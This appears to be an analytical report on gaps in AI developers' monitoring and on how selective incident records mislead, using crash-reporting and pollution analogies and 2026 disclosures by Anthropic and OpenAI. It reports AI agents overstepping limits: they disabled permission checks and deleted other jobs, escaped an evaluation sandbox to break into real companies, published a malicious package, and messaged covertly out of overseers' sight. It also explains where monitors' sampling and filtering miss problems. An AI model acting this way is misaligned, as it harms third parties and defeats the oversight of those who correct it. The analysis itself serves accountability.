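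Suppose two manufacturers' systems are each involved in 100 reportable crashes. One manufacturer receives data from its cars and learns of 95, while the other relies on customer reports and learns of 40. The first would look more than twice as dangerous in NHTSA's files. NHTSA gives no estimate of how large this effect is in practice. Differences between real companies' crash counts could also reflect safer technology or fewer miles driven, and NHTSA does not require companies to report mileage.

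NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets the current crash-reporting rules, which took effect in June 2025 and run until April 2028. Companies have five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an air bag or involves a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, the five-day rule also covers crashes after which a vehicle needs towing, and companies must report many less serious crashes monthly. Penalties can reach $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

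The deadlines run from the day a company receives notice of the crash, which may come from its cars, a customer, a lawsuit or a news report. The company can't delay reporting because it hasn't verified the facts. But if its cars transmit nothing and nobody tells it about a crash, it has nothing to report. Earlier versions of the order required companies to file every month even if they had no crashes. NHTSA has dropped that requirement to reduce paperwork, so a company that had no crashes and a company that heard of none now both file nothing.

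NHTSA decided in May 2026 to keep these terms for now. Its *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) describes the order as an early warning of defects and mentions plans to make it a permanent regulation. Incomplete data can still help find defects, because one detailed report may be enough to start an investigation, but it becomes a problem when people use the same reports to rank companies.

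Thorough recording can also distort comparisons with human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2026) described its study of self-driving vehicles in a comment to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA. IIHS discarded 25% of the unique crash records because the event was not a crash, did not happen on a public road or occurred while a person was driving. Of the rest, 78% were milder than the crashes people typically report to the police. Only about one record in six was comparable with the human figures, so comparing the raw totals would have made the self-driving vehicles look far worse than they were. IIHS asked NHTSA to collect monthly mileage by location.

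An AI developer resembles the well-instrumented company when people use its own app, but is closer to the Level 2 manufacturer when they use its model through a partner's cloud. A total that combines incidents from both routes will mostly describe those in the app. Publishing the number of conversations on each route would be like reporting mileage, but it would not show how many incidents the developer never heard about.

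### How far the cases apply to AI

Most of these gaps had ordinary causes. European companies faced an uncertain law, the EPA wanted to save money, and cars differ in the equipment they carry. The hospitals that recorded more clots were, if anything, trying harder. Only the pollution studies offer real evidence of strategic behavior. Mu and colleagues compared more than a thousand monitors and found suspicious patterns, but even they could not prove what any agency intended. An outsider studying one AI developer has only a single record, so a fall in recorded incidents after a cut in monitoring is weak evidence of bad faith.

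The pollution researchers had an independent measurement of the harm, which AI researchers mostly lack. Dirty air reaches other monitors and shows up in satellite images that anyone can examine years later, so Zou could go back to 2001. A conversation with an AI assistant usually leaves no comparable public record.

AI monitoring can also change faster and less visibly. The European gap followed a public change in the law on a known date. A developer can raise a classifier's threshold for all of its traffic in an afternoon. It can also reduce monitoring by accident, as Anthropic did when a setting switched off the flagging of contractors' conversations.

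AI developers can run experiments that would be difficult in other fields. A hospital can't go back and scan last year's patients, but a developer that still has its logs can search old conversations with a better classifier. It could also randomly assign accounts to heavier or lighter review and tell users which they had. If the examined conversations contained incidents at the same rate in both groups, being watched probably had little effect on users' behavior. If the rate was higher in the lightly reviewed accounts, the developer would know that its usual figures were too low, much as Zou found that air pollution was worse on unmonitored days.

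## What have AI developers disclosed about use they did not observe?

In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report that described several kinds of use it had failed to monitor. That summer, Anthropic and OpenAI also published accounts of AI agents that had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. How much each company could learn afterwards depended largely on whether it had kept a record.

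### Contractors without classifiers

Anthropic hires outside workers through vendors to talk to its models and rate their answers. The Next Web reports that the biological-weapons classifiers were off for these contractors between May 2025 and April 2026, and that about 50,000 people had access in that period and generated around 133 million exchanges.

The setting that caused this gap turned off both blocking and the logging of flags. If reviewers had kept receiving flags, they might have asked why the model had answered. With no flags logged, the platforms appeared to have a clean record for eleven months.

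The absence of flags was suspicious because some of the workers were red-teamers, whose job is to provoke a model into giving dangerous answers. A monitor that flags nothing in their work is probably broken. Anthropic could have caught the fault much sooner by comparing the number of flags it expected from these platforms with the number it received.

The vendors that employed the workers had vetted them, but Anthropic had not. According to The Next Web, Anthropic conceded that many vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers it worries about. Anthropic added in a footnote that, before April 2026, someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with a vendor, for instance as a red-teamer.

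To find out what it had missed, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message the workers had sent and look for harmful biology. The model marked 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same platforms, and 378 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming conversations. They found a handful that could have served harmful as well as legitimate purposes, but no clearly concerning misuse.

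This is good evidence about the 62 conversations but weaker evidence about the red-teaming. An attacker would have been hardest to spot among the red-teamers, because they are expected to ask about dangerous biology. If 34 of the 378 conversations had been genuine attempts to get help, a random sample of 30 would still have missed all of them about 5% of the time. The company had just scanned the messages from 133 million exchanges, so reading the other 348 conversations would have been a modest amount of extra work.

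The result also depends on the share of harmful biology that Sonnet 5 detects. Anthropic could estimate this from the same data. If it knows which red-teaming exercises involved dangerous requests, it can check how many of those exercises the scan flagged.

Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. According to ai.rud.is, the reasoning is that building a biological weapon would take sustained help over weeks. Mowshowitz is less sure that short exchanges are safe, since an attacker stuck on one step might need only one good answer. If he is right, a single missed conversation could matter, so the scan would have to be very sensitive to be reassuring.

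Anthropic found no misuse, but it raised its February risk rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons from "very low but not negligible" to low. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) had listed manual vetting of users exempted from the classifiers among the company's protections, but thousands of contractors were exempt by accident at the time, and Anthropic had not vetted them. The company now says it had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk.

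Anthropic also thinks it more likely that it has other gaps of this kind. That seems right, because the lapse showed a good deal about how far Anthropic could trust its own list of safeguards, though little about what contractors do with a model.

Anthropic learned of another problem on the same platforms from an outside tip. In April 2026, the company confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key and had used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could reach Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological classifiers. Anthropic closed off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but it had been open for several weeks by then.

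### How much of its own staff's use Anthropic checks

Anthropic has published the share of its staff's Claude use that its automated monitors read. Two Claude models review this use after it happens. Opus 4.6 reads only the monitored model's output, while Opus 4.8 also reads the prompts. The table gives the rates that Mowshowitz quotes from the August report.

| Staff use of Claude | Monitor | Share read |
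|---|---|---|
| Replies with written reasoning, from the most common agent software | Opus 4.6 | All |
| Other replies with written reasoning and signs of tool use | Opus 4.6 | 5% |
| Actions that might have a real impact, in the most common coding-agent software | Opus 4.8 | 25% |
| Anything that Opus 4.6 flags | Opus 4.8 | All |
| Other API traffic with signs of tool use | Opus 4.8 | 0.2% |
| All traffic | Opus 4.8 | 0.02%, not consistently |
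| Some non-coding use | None | None, though Anthropic logs most of it |

These rates apply to most of Anthropic's staff. The highest is 5,000 times the lowest, so a developer with such a system could truthfully claim that it monitors all the written reasoning of its most common agents, or that it samples one interaction in 5,000. A reader who heard only one of these claims would badly misjudge how much the developer monitors overall.

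Anthropic concentrates its monitoring on agents that can take consequential actions, which is a sensible use of limited effort. Only the 0.02% sample resembles a random check on everything, so it is Anthropic's best evidence of how many problems occur where it doesn't already suspect them. But the sample is so small and inconsistent that it gives a poor estimate. Mowshowitz recommends giving every output, however harmless it looks, some chance of random inspection.

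Real problems can also be lost after the monitors flag them. Further software removes common false alarms, and researchers then read about 50 of the remaining cases a week. According to Mowshowitz, this filtering cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also removed most of the real problems. If it discarded half of the real problems flagged among the coding actions that Anthropic samples at 25%, only one in eight of the problems in those actions would reach a researcher, even if Opus 4.8 recognised every problem it read. This does not count any that Opus 4.6 had caught separately.

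Mowshowitz is not very worried if the filter loses cases at random, because a model that misbehaved often would still get caught. He worries more about predictable losses. If the filter always discards the same kind of problem, researchers could read 50 cases a week for years without seeing it, however common it is.

The blog ai.rud.is makes the more damaging claim that all the cyber incidents behind Anthropic's new misalignment rating happened in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. The blog is the only source for this claim, and it doesn't quote the passage it relies on. The blog also attributes the new rating mainly to tests that the UK AI Security Institute ran, and those tests would not obviously count as Anthropic's internal traffic.

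If the claim is true of the break-ins that Anthropic found in its own evaluations, its importance depends on whether Anthropic sampled whole runs or individual requests. The break-ins involved seven test runs, each lasting about 10 to 34 hours. If Anthropic had sampled 0.2% of whole runs, it would have had a 1.4% chance of picking any of the seven. If it had sampled 0.2% of individual requests, it would have had an 86% chance of reading at least one request from a run that contained 1,000. But a single request might have looked like a normal part of the exercise, since the model was supposed to be hacking something.

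The published rates apply to the system as it was in July. On 31 August, Anthropic wrote that it had since extended this monitoring to most other forms of internal agent use involving its frontier models.

### The agents that deleted jobs

In one incident in the August report, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic neither logged this employee's AI use nor covered it with automated monitoring, so it had no record to review afterward. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started further agents with their permission checks switched off, and these also ran unmonitored. One of them deleted a large number of other jobs on the cluster.

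Anthropic discovered the agents because of the missing jobs. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and deleted the others by mistake, but as ai.rud.is points out, the company cannot confirm this without a record. A transcript might have shown whether the agent confused two lists of jobs or knowingly deleted other people's jobs to make room for its own. These explanations need different fixes, and Anthropic largely has to guess which fix is right.

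The incident also shows that, without monitoring, the failures likely to surface are those that people notice themselves, such as deleted jobs, whose owners see that they are gone. If the agent had instead copied a sensitive file or slightly altered an experiment's results, no one might have noticed, and Anthropic would then have counted one fewer incident. The company says it now has controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping their permission checks. When it published the report, its monitoring still didn't cover every employee or all use of its most sensitive clusters.

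### Test runs that nobody had searched

Anthropic had far better records of its cybersecurity evaluations, but it had generally reviewed only a sample of them. Although these evaluations were tests rather than deployed use, they are relevant here because the models reached real organisations and Anthropic had the evidence in storage for months.

Anthropic began its search of 141,006 test runs on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company had found all three break-ins by the end of the second day.

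In each incident, Claude was attempting a capture-the-flag exercise, which involves breaking into a target machine and retrieving secret information. Claude was told it had no internet access, but the test environment, which an outside partner had built, was connected. In one case, Claude reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's live data. In another, it published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three affected organisations before publishing its account of the incidents, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

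A search that found three break-ins in two days could have found at least some of them earlier, so the effort required is a poor explanation for why Anthropic had not run one. A better explanation is that Anthropic thought the environment was sealed, and people seldom search for internet attacks by a model they believe is offline. That makes the gap easier to understand, but it also means Anthropic chose where to look based on a belief it had not tested.

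The quick search missed the fourth incident because Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts. Anthropic found the missing transcripts in August while assembling records for an outside review by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. The incident happened in January 2026, three months before the earliest of the others, and had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

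Closer reading also changed Anthropic's view of the incidents it already knew about. In July, it had described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. After further experiments, Anthropic concluded that the models had shown biased reasoning and recklessness, and that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. A developer that reviews its incidents only briefly may count them correctly but misjudge how serious they are.

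Casar (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives, wrote to Anthropic on 10 August about the incidents and found its reply insufficient. In a second letter, on 2 September, he complained that the company had not released the logs and had not fully answered most of his questions. He had asked what period, models and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered, and whether Anthropic could now affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. He also asked whether anyone had noticed unusual network traffic before 23 July, and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs.

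These were good questions because the figure of 141,006 means little unless readers know what it left out, as the fourth incident showed. Casar also asked how many times in the past year a model in use inside Anthropic had acted outside its authorised environment. An answer would have been more informative than a list of three incidents, if Anthropic had also said how much of that use it had examined.

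Casar concluded that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggested its systems would ever have caught the incidents. This is fair for the systems Anthropic had in July. Anthropic has acknowledged that neither it nor its partner knew about the open connection until the review. Anthropic called the review proactive, which is true in that none of the victims had complained, but OpenAI's announcement had prompted the review.

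Anthropic has since built monitors that can stop a run in progress, and reports that they reliably catch this kind of behavior. Outsiders cannot test this claim without the logs, an objection Casar raised to an earlier assurance about the safeguards on Anthropic's public models. Anthropic has partly addressed the objection by publishing the transcript of the malicious package and signing an agreement that gives METR wide access to its records and staff, initially for eight weeks.

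### A warning that OpenAI staff saw

*Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) describes how agents at OpenAI turned a package repository, a store of reusable software, into a message board in July. Roughly 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages in five days.

According to Casar's letter, OpenAI has acknowledged that an internal team saw the models communicating without authorisation as early as late May. Nobody escalated the matter. At least a month therefore passed after someone at the company saw an important part of the problem.

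The monitoring had worked, but staff failed to recognise what the messages meant or to tell someone who would, so more monitoring would not have solved the problem. A developer can reduce that kind of failure by deciding in advance which observations must go to senior staff, and how quickly. Anthropic has had a milder version of this problem. It found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed its monitors' warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

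A developer that sees a warning and does nothing may be more to blame than one that never looked, because it had a chance to prevent the harm. Noticing the warning also leaves better evidence. OpenAI could establish that its staff had missed a chance in May because a team had noticed the messages. OpenAI's conduct would have seemed more excusable if nobody had been looking, so a developer that cares mainly about appearances could wrongly conclude, from this case or from the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, that it should monitor less.

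### What silence from other developers is worth

None of these cases shows a developer choosing to be ignorant. The contractor gap dates from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with the classifiers, so it did not follow a run of bad results, and the company had no obvious reason to want it. The job-deleting agents were outside monitoring because of outdated instructions. Anthropic chose its sampling rates, but it also published them, and a company using a 0.2% rate to stay ignorant would have been unlikely to do that. The failure to search the evaluations is harder to excuse because searching them was easy, but a mistaken belief that the models were offline is an adequate explanation.

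The cases are evidence that serious problems can persist for months in places a developer does not monitor, but they can't show how common such problems are. Lemieux and Abouzeid, who analyse 18 incidents from 2026, warn that the record is "selected by disclosure" and do not estimate how often AI agents misbehave in these ways. An incident enters the record only if someone notices it and decides to publish it.

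Under these conditions, a developer's silence is only weak evidence that it has no serious monitoring gap. As a rough calculation, suppose that 80% of developers have such a gap, that half of those find it, and that half of the finders publish. Then 20% of all developers disclose a gap. The other 80% stay silent, and three-quarters of them have one. An outsider who hears nothing should therefore lower the probability of a gap only from 80% to 75%. Developers that disclosed a gap have had the chance to close it, so they may now have better monitoring than most of the silent ones.

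The assumed percentages could be quite wrong. A lack of disclosures would be reassuring if nearly every developer found and published its monitoring gaps. But Anthropic took eleven months to end one gap and discovered another only because of a rival's announcement, which suggests that such gaps are hard to find even for a company with staff assigned to the task.

Outside assessments have so far done little to correct for this selection. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they monitored those models. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behavior but varied in quality. METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so readers cannot tell whose monitoring was weak.

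The terms also protected the participants. Any company could have withdrawn before approving the release of its private information, and METR would not have announced the withdrawal. Companies could redact or anonymise the information they shared, and METR pointed this out only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solid enough nor relevant enough to its main assessment. It discloses all this and wants clearer disclosure standards in future. Taking part still counts in a company's favour because it gave an outsider a chance to find problems, but the published report cannot establish that any of the four companies is free of them.

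Even Anthropic's August report is selective. The company had a Claude model with access to internal documents check whether the draft omitted or misrepresented anything. The Next Web reports that Claude's review described the report as largely faithful, but criticized Anthropic for completely redacting one of the incidents most informative about its models' alignment. The review said the company could have published a more abstract version, and Anthropic called the criticisms fair. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body, can demand an external review of these reports, but had not used that power.

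The Next Web also wrote in August that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. OpenAI released a full technical report on the Hugging Face attack later that month. This narrows the difference, but a report on one incident is not a list of the places a company fails to monitor.

Anthropic's disclosure had a mixed reception. The Next Web's headline was about 133 million chats with the bioweapon filters off. A developer that had never scanned its contractors' conversations would have avoided that headline. Mowshowitz thought slightly better of Anthropic after reading the whole report, because he had expected mistakes at least as bad but had not expected the company to publish them. He said he would change his mind if it turned out to be withholding worse ones.

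Disclosure can also lead other developers to look for similar failures. Anthropic says it publishes such failures partly so that others will check for the same gaps, and it began its own search in July because OpenAI had published first.

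## When is privacy a good reason not to inspect use?

Anthropic could check what its contractors had done because it had kept their conversations. Hospitals and law firms would have good reason to object if a developer kept and searched theirs.

### The case for not looking

Suppose a doctor uses an AI assistant to summarise notes on a patient's HIV treatment. The patient spoke in confidence, has no contract with the developer and may never have heard of it. If one of the developer's reviewers opens the conversation, a stranger learns something the patient meant only for the clinic. Lawyers have a similar problem, because showing a client's papers to an outsider can weaken the privilege that keeps them out of court. Banks hold unpublished information about companies, and the law stops people from trading on it. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports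 that many customers saw the value of having a person check suspicious conversations, but needed their own staff to do it.

Reviewers also read far more innocent conversations than harmful ones. In the invented case, they read 10,000 conversations in April to find 20 incidents, so 9,980 of the conversations were innocent. For a harm with five cases per million conversations, reviewers sampling at random would read about 200,000 conversations for every case they found. Classifiers reduce that number, but the innocent conversations they flag are often sensitive, such as a nurse's question about overdoses.

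Stored text can also reach people the developer never meant to show it to, through theft or a court order. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* describes a copyright suit by The New York Times in which a court ordered OpenAI to keep chat logs that were due for deletion, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero data retention (ZDR), because it had never kept their data. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned in June 2026 that safety monitoring and potential government visibility had become "adjacent concepts".

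People who think someone may be reading are likely to say less. A woman asking how to leave a violent husband might omit details that would get her useful advice. Businesses can switch to a rival that keeps no user data or to a downloadable model that nobody monitors. A strict requirement to retain data could therefore result in a developer seeing less than it would under a milder one.

### What European data protection law allows

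The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) turns some of these concerns into legal duties. Its data minimisation principle allows an organisation to process only the personal data it needs for its purpose. Its storage limitation principle allows the organisation to keep data that identify people only for as long as that purpose requires. A developer that kept every conversation for ten years, in case someone built a better classifier, would struggle to satisfy either principle.

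But both principles depend on the purpose of the processing, and safety can be a lawful purpose. The GDPR lets an organisation process personal data for a legitimate interest if the processing is necessary and the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh that interest. The regulation's recitals, which help courts interpret it, give fraud prevention and network security as examples, provided that the processing is strictly necessary. A developer could probably defend an automated scan for fake invoices. It could probably also defend keeping logs for 30 days if it could show that a shorter period would cause it to miss attacks. It would need a further justification to process information about health and other especially sensitive subjects.

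A business customer such as a hospital is usually the "controller", which decides why and how to use the data, and the developer is a "processor", which must follow the customer's instructions. If the developer reads patient notes for its own safety purposes, it may become a controller too and need its own legal basis. The hospital can remove much of this difficulty by agreeing to the scan in its contract.

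The GDPR therefore seldom determines whether a developer may monitor. It more often limits how much text the developer may keep, for how long, and who may read it. Other laws can be stricter. Some companies stopped scanning for child abuse material in 2020 because separate EU rules on the confidentiality of communications began to apply to them. A developer that blames the law for a gap in its monitoring should be able to name the rule and explain why a narrower scan would also break it.

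### The retention dispute of 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring business customers to accept 30 days of data retention for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Customers with ZDR could keep it only for earlier models. Anthropic's reason, described earlier, was that some attacks become visible only across many requests. It promised that by default none of its staff could read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers could open them in certain cases, such as after an automated flag, and a log they could not alter would record each access.

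Many businesses declined to use Fable 5, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*. The ARC Prize Foundation would not run its verified reasoning tests on the model because Anthropic would then have held its secret questions. In *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This*, Lutkus (2026) told professionals to consider the rule before processing another sensitive document. The cost to Anthropic is hard to judge from outside, partly because the company also withdrew its Mythos-class models on 12 June and did not restore Fable 5 until 1 July.

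Anthropic had expected resistance to the rule. It wrote in its August risk report, which Axios quotes, that the rule would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)". But it kept the rule, which it called essential for detecting and preventing sophisticated attacks.

The next week, OpenAI declined to follow Anthropic and promised to keep offering ZDR to eligible API customers, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), published on 19 August. It also previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP), which looks for patterns across requests without letting OpenAI's staff read them. Without naming Anthropic, OpenAI said that some recent models had come with retention requirements that conflicted with customers' obligations.

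Bloomberg reported the next day that Anthropic would soften its rule. On 1 September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), under which customers can keep the monitored data in their own cloud accounts. Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and the new Fable 5.1 with ZDR. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, attributes the change to pushback from businesses. The headline slightly overstates the change, because customers using EFS must still store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor, according to The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models*.

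Competition from OpenAI may have affected the timing of EFS and Anthropic's temporary ZDR offer more than the design of EFS. Anthropic says it developed EFS with more than 100 customers, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that members of a group of large US banks and other companies spent months on the design. That work must have begun well before 19 August.

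By default, Anthropic still retains data from its strongest models, including Fable 5.2, for at least 30 days. EFS reached public beta in late November (Bonifacic, 2026, *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*; Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*). It works on Anthropic's platform and on Amazon's and Google's clouds, and Anthropic says Microsoft Foundry support will follow. Anthropic also still offers eligible customers temporary ZDR for their internal applications, according to its Covered Models page. OpenAI's documentation now lists ordinary ZDR and ZDR with PSP as separate arrangements.

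### How the two designs work

An OpenAI manager gave Axios an example of what PSP should catch. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Suppose a thief does this with a login stolen from a bank employee, asking the two questions ten days apart.

To use ZDR with PSP, the bank must set up storage that it controls. When the first question arrives, OpenAI's usual filters find nothing alarming and the model answers. The exchange stays in the bank's storage, and OpenAI keeps no copy. After the second question, OpenAI's software can analyse both exchanges together. If it detects preparation for an attack, OpenAI's staff learn the alert's category and severity but see none of the text. OpenAI can use that information to decide whether to act against the account. The bank receives the full alert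 and can look up both conversations. If it wants to appeal or help with an investigation, it can choose to send OpenAI the text.

OpenAI has two other arrangements, which it can impose on an individual customer for specific models after written notice. Under Private Retention, formerly called Eyes Off, OpenAI stores the customer's content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure, and no person reviews it unless the law requires. For its main text service, OpenAI may keep flagged content and a sample of requests for automated review. OpenAI could later run a better classifier on the sample and find harms that the first one missed. Safety Retention, described earlier, lets people at OpenAI read flagged content. The company promised a technical white paper on PSP for September, and its documentation now refers customers to a white paper for more about Private Retention.

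With EFS, the bank's prompts and responses go to its own cloud account. Once they are there, neither Anthropic nor the cloud company keeps a copy. The bank sets the access rules and can encrypt the data with its own keys. Automated systems scan a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as stolen logins or attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. They also check for AI agents that exceed their users' intentions, for instance by breaking into an internal database.

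When the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates an alert that Anthropic calls a Safety Case, which is unrelated to the structured arguments that safety engineers call safety cases. The alert contains no prompts or responses. The bank's security team collects it and investigates using the conversations in the bank's own storage. On Amazon Bedrock and Google-managed deployments, the cloud company runs the monitoring instead of Anthropic.

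| Arrangement | Where the text stays | What the developer's staff can see | Who investigates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day default, on its own platform | Anthropic's servers | Flagged conversations | Anthropic |
| EFS with all privacy options on | The customer's cloud account | No text | The customer |
| OpenAI's ZDR with PSP | The customer's storage | Category and severity of alerts | The customer |
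| OpenAI's Private Retention with PSP | OpenAI's servers, encrypted | Category and severity of alerts | The customer |
| OpenAI's Safety Retention | OpenAI's servers | Flagged content | OpenAI |

Customers choose each part of EFS separately, so a company could store its own data and still let Anthropic's staff review flagged conversations. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but the customer pays its cloud provider for storage and data transfer.

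Accounts differ on how long EFS customers must keep their data. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that the 30-day requirement remains, while The Stack writes that customers store data under their own retention policies. If a customer could keep data for only seven days, the monitoring would miss the thief's ten-day gap.

The developer's software can still read a customer's text when the customer holds the encryption keys, because a model has to read a prompt to answer it and a monitor has to read a conversation to judge it. OpenAI allows extra restrictions only if its systems can still encrypt and decrypt the data, according to its guide to customer-managed keys for a related service. A customer that holds the keys can cut off access later, and a thief who copied the stored files could not read them. These protections are substantial, but they will not satisfy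 a customer that objects to any automated reading.

### Analysing use in bulk

A developer can also learn what people do with a model without anyone reading individual conversations. Anthropic introduced a tool for this, Clio, in December 2024. Claude first summarises each conversation, leaving out details that could identify anyone. Software groups similar summaries, and Claude gives each group a title and a description. Clio then discards groups with too few users or conversations and arranges the rest into a hierarchy that analysts can browse.

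Anthropic tested Clio on a million conversations from its consumer service. It has since used the tool for its Economic Index, a series of reports on the kinds of work people give to Claude. Anthropic also uses Clio for safety. The tool exposed a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines, although no single conversation had broken Anthropic's rules. It also found harmful requests that the company's classifiers had missed because the user was asking for a translation. For safety work, Anthropic lets a small number of authorised staff trace a group of conversations back to individual accounts, so the privacy protection is weaker than in the economic research.

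A tool like Clio would be good at finding the 2,000 frauds a month in the invented case, especially if many users asked for the same kind of fake invoice, but poor at finding five requests for advice on poisoning someone, because the rule that protects people in small groups also hides rare harms. Clio also needs text to summarise. A developer could run it on data in a customer's storage and export only totals, but could not run it on conversations that nobody kept.

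### What remains hidden

All of these designs depend to some degree on the customer's honesty. The bank will welcome an alert if a thief is using its account, but if its own managers are using a model to deceive borrowers, the alert goes to those managers or their employees. OpenAI would at least see a category and a severity, and could suspend the account. But it could not read the conversations to check whether the alert was right, and the customer could say it was a false alarm. Anthropic's announcement describes flags going directly to customers and does not mention Anthropic receiving a copy.

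Both companies restrict these arrangements to eligible customers. An established bank is less likely to commit crimes openly than an anonymous user with a new account, and it has more to lose. Still, an honest organisation may not want to investigate its own staff. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) quotes the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia, who argues that ZDR moves the burden of investigation without removing it. The customer then also takes on the incentives to avoid knowledge. A company that would rather not act on alerts about its own agents could assign those alerts to a team too small to read them.

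Harm spread across several customers is even harder to detect. Suppose a criminal asks half of his questions through a bank's assistant and the other half through a retailer's. Each company stores one harmless-looking half under its own keys. The monitoring may flag neither half, leaving no alerts to compare. OpenAI lists coordination across accounts among the risks that call for better monitoring, and Anthropic also wants to link activity across accounts. Linking activity is simpler when all the accounts belong to one customer. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's announcement explains how its software would connect text held by two customers who do not share data.

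These designs also make monitoring mistakes harder to find. Anthropic's staff cannot read unflagged EFS conversations to see what the software missed, and the company does not use the data to train its classifiers. The customer could read those conversations but has little reason to. False alarms are easier to notice because somebody has to investigate them, but the developer may never hear the outcome.

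Outsiders have even less evidence to judge by. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published an independent audit of its design when *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* appeared. Companies can give outsiders more evidence. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes a system that handles users' messages inside a sealed part of a server. Before a phone sends anything, it checks the identity of the server's code against a ledger that another company keeps. Meta also hired a security firm, NCC Group (2025), to assess the message-summary service built on the system, and the firm produced a 76-page report.

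That kind of check can show that a server is running the promised code and that staff have no way in, but separate tests would be needed to show that the code can detect fraud. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who heads OpenAI's team for privacy-preserving infrastructure, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges. Updates are particularly difficult because a developer that changes its classifier also changes the code that outsiders approved.

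The designs could also make a developer's incident count harder to interpret. Suppose a developer confirms 100 incidents a month, 40 of them among large business customers. It moves those customers to a system like EFS, which catches 70 of their incidents a month instead of 40. The customers now confirm those 70 themselves and do not report them to the developer, so the developer's count falls from 100 to 60. Monitoring has improved and the model has not changed, but the published count makes the model look much safer.

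### Telling a reason from a pretext

Outsiders cannot see why a developer chose privacy over inspection, but they can check whether its conduct fits the reason it gives. A developer that cares about both privacy and safety will want a monitoring method that exposes less user data. If someone offers it such a method at a reasonable cost and it refuses, privacy is a poor explanation for its continued failure to inspect use.

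OpenAI does fairly well here, because it announced a less intrusive method when it promised to keep ZDR. Its record will depend on how many customers use that method. If customers using the most capable models can stay on ordinary ZDR indefinitely, OpenAI will have left a gap in monitoring that it knows how to narrow. Some delay could be justified, since customers have to build and pay for the storage.

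Anthropic first chose the more intrusive method, in June, and accepted the commercial risk, which is some evidence that it believed its safety argument. Its temporary ZDR offer fits that argument less well. In August, the company called retention essential, but less than a month later it let eligible customers go without it before the replacement was ready. Limiting the offer to internal applications lowers the risk from strangers, but an employee's login can still be stolen and an agent can still misbehave. Commercial pressure seems a more likely explanation for the offer than a wish not to know. Now that EFS is in public beta, the offer should end fairly soon on the platforms that support it. If Anthropic kept extending it there, the privacy argument would be less convincing.

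Privacy is also a weaker reason not to inspect use when the developer already keeps the same text for another purpose. A thief or a court can reach any conversation stored on its servers, and an automated safety scan adds little to that risk. A developer that searches conversations for product ideas can't credibly cite privacy as a reason not to scan them for fraud.

Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's published policy for business customers fits that description. Both companies say they do not train models on business customers' data without permission, but both store some text for customers who have opted out of ordinary safety logging. OpenAI can store responses under Modified Abuse Monitoring, and Anthropic keeps files that zero-data-retention customers upload through one of its services until the customers delete them. In both cases, the customer has asked for the storage for its own use.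 A company can offer this arrangement in good faith, but the remaining privacy argument is mainly about who reads the text, and an automated scan that reports only a category would largely answer it.

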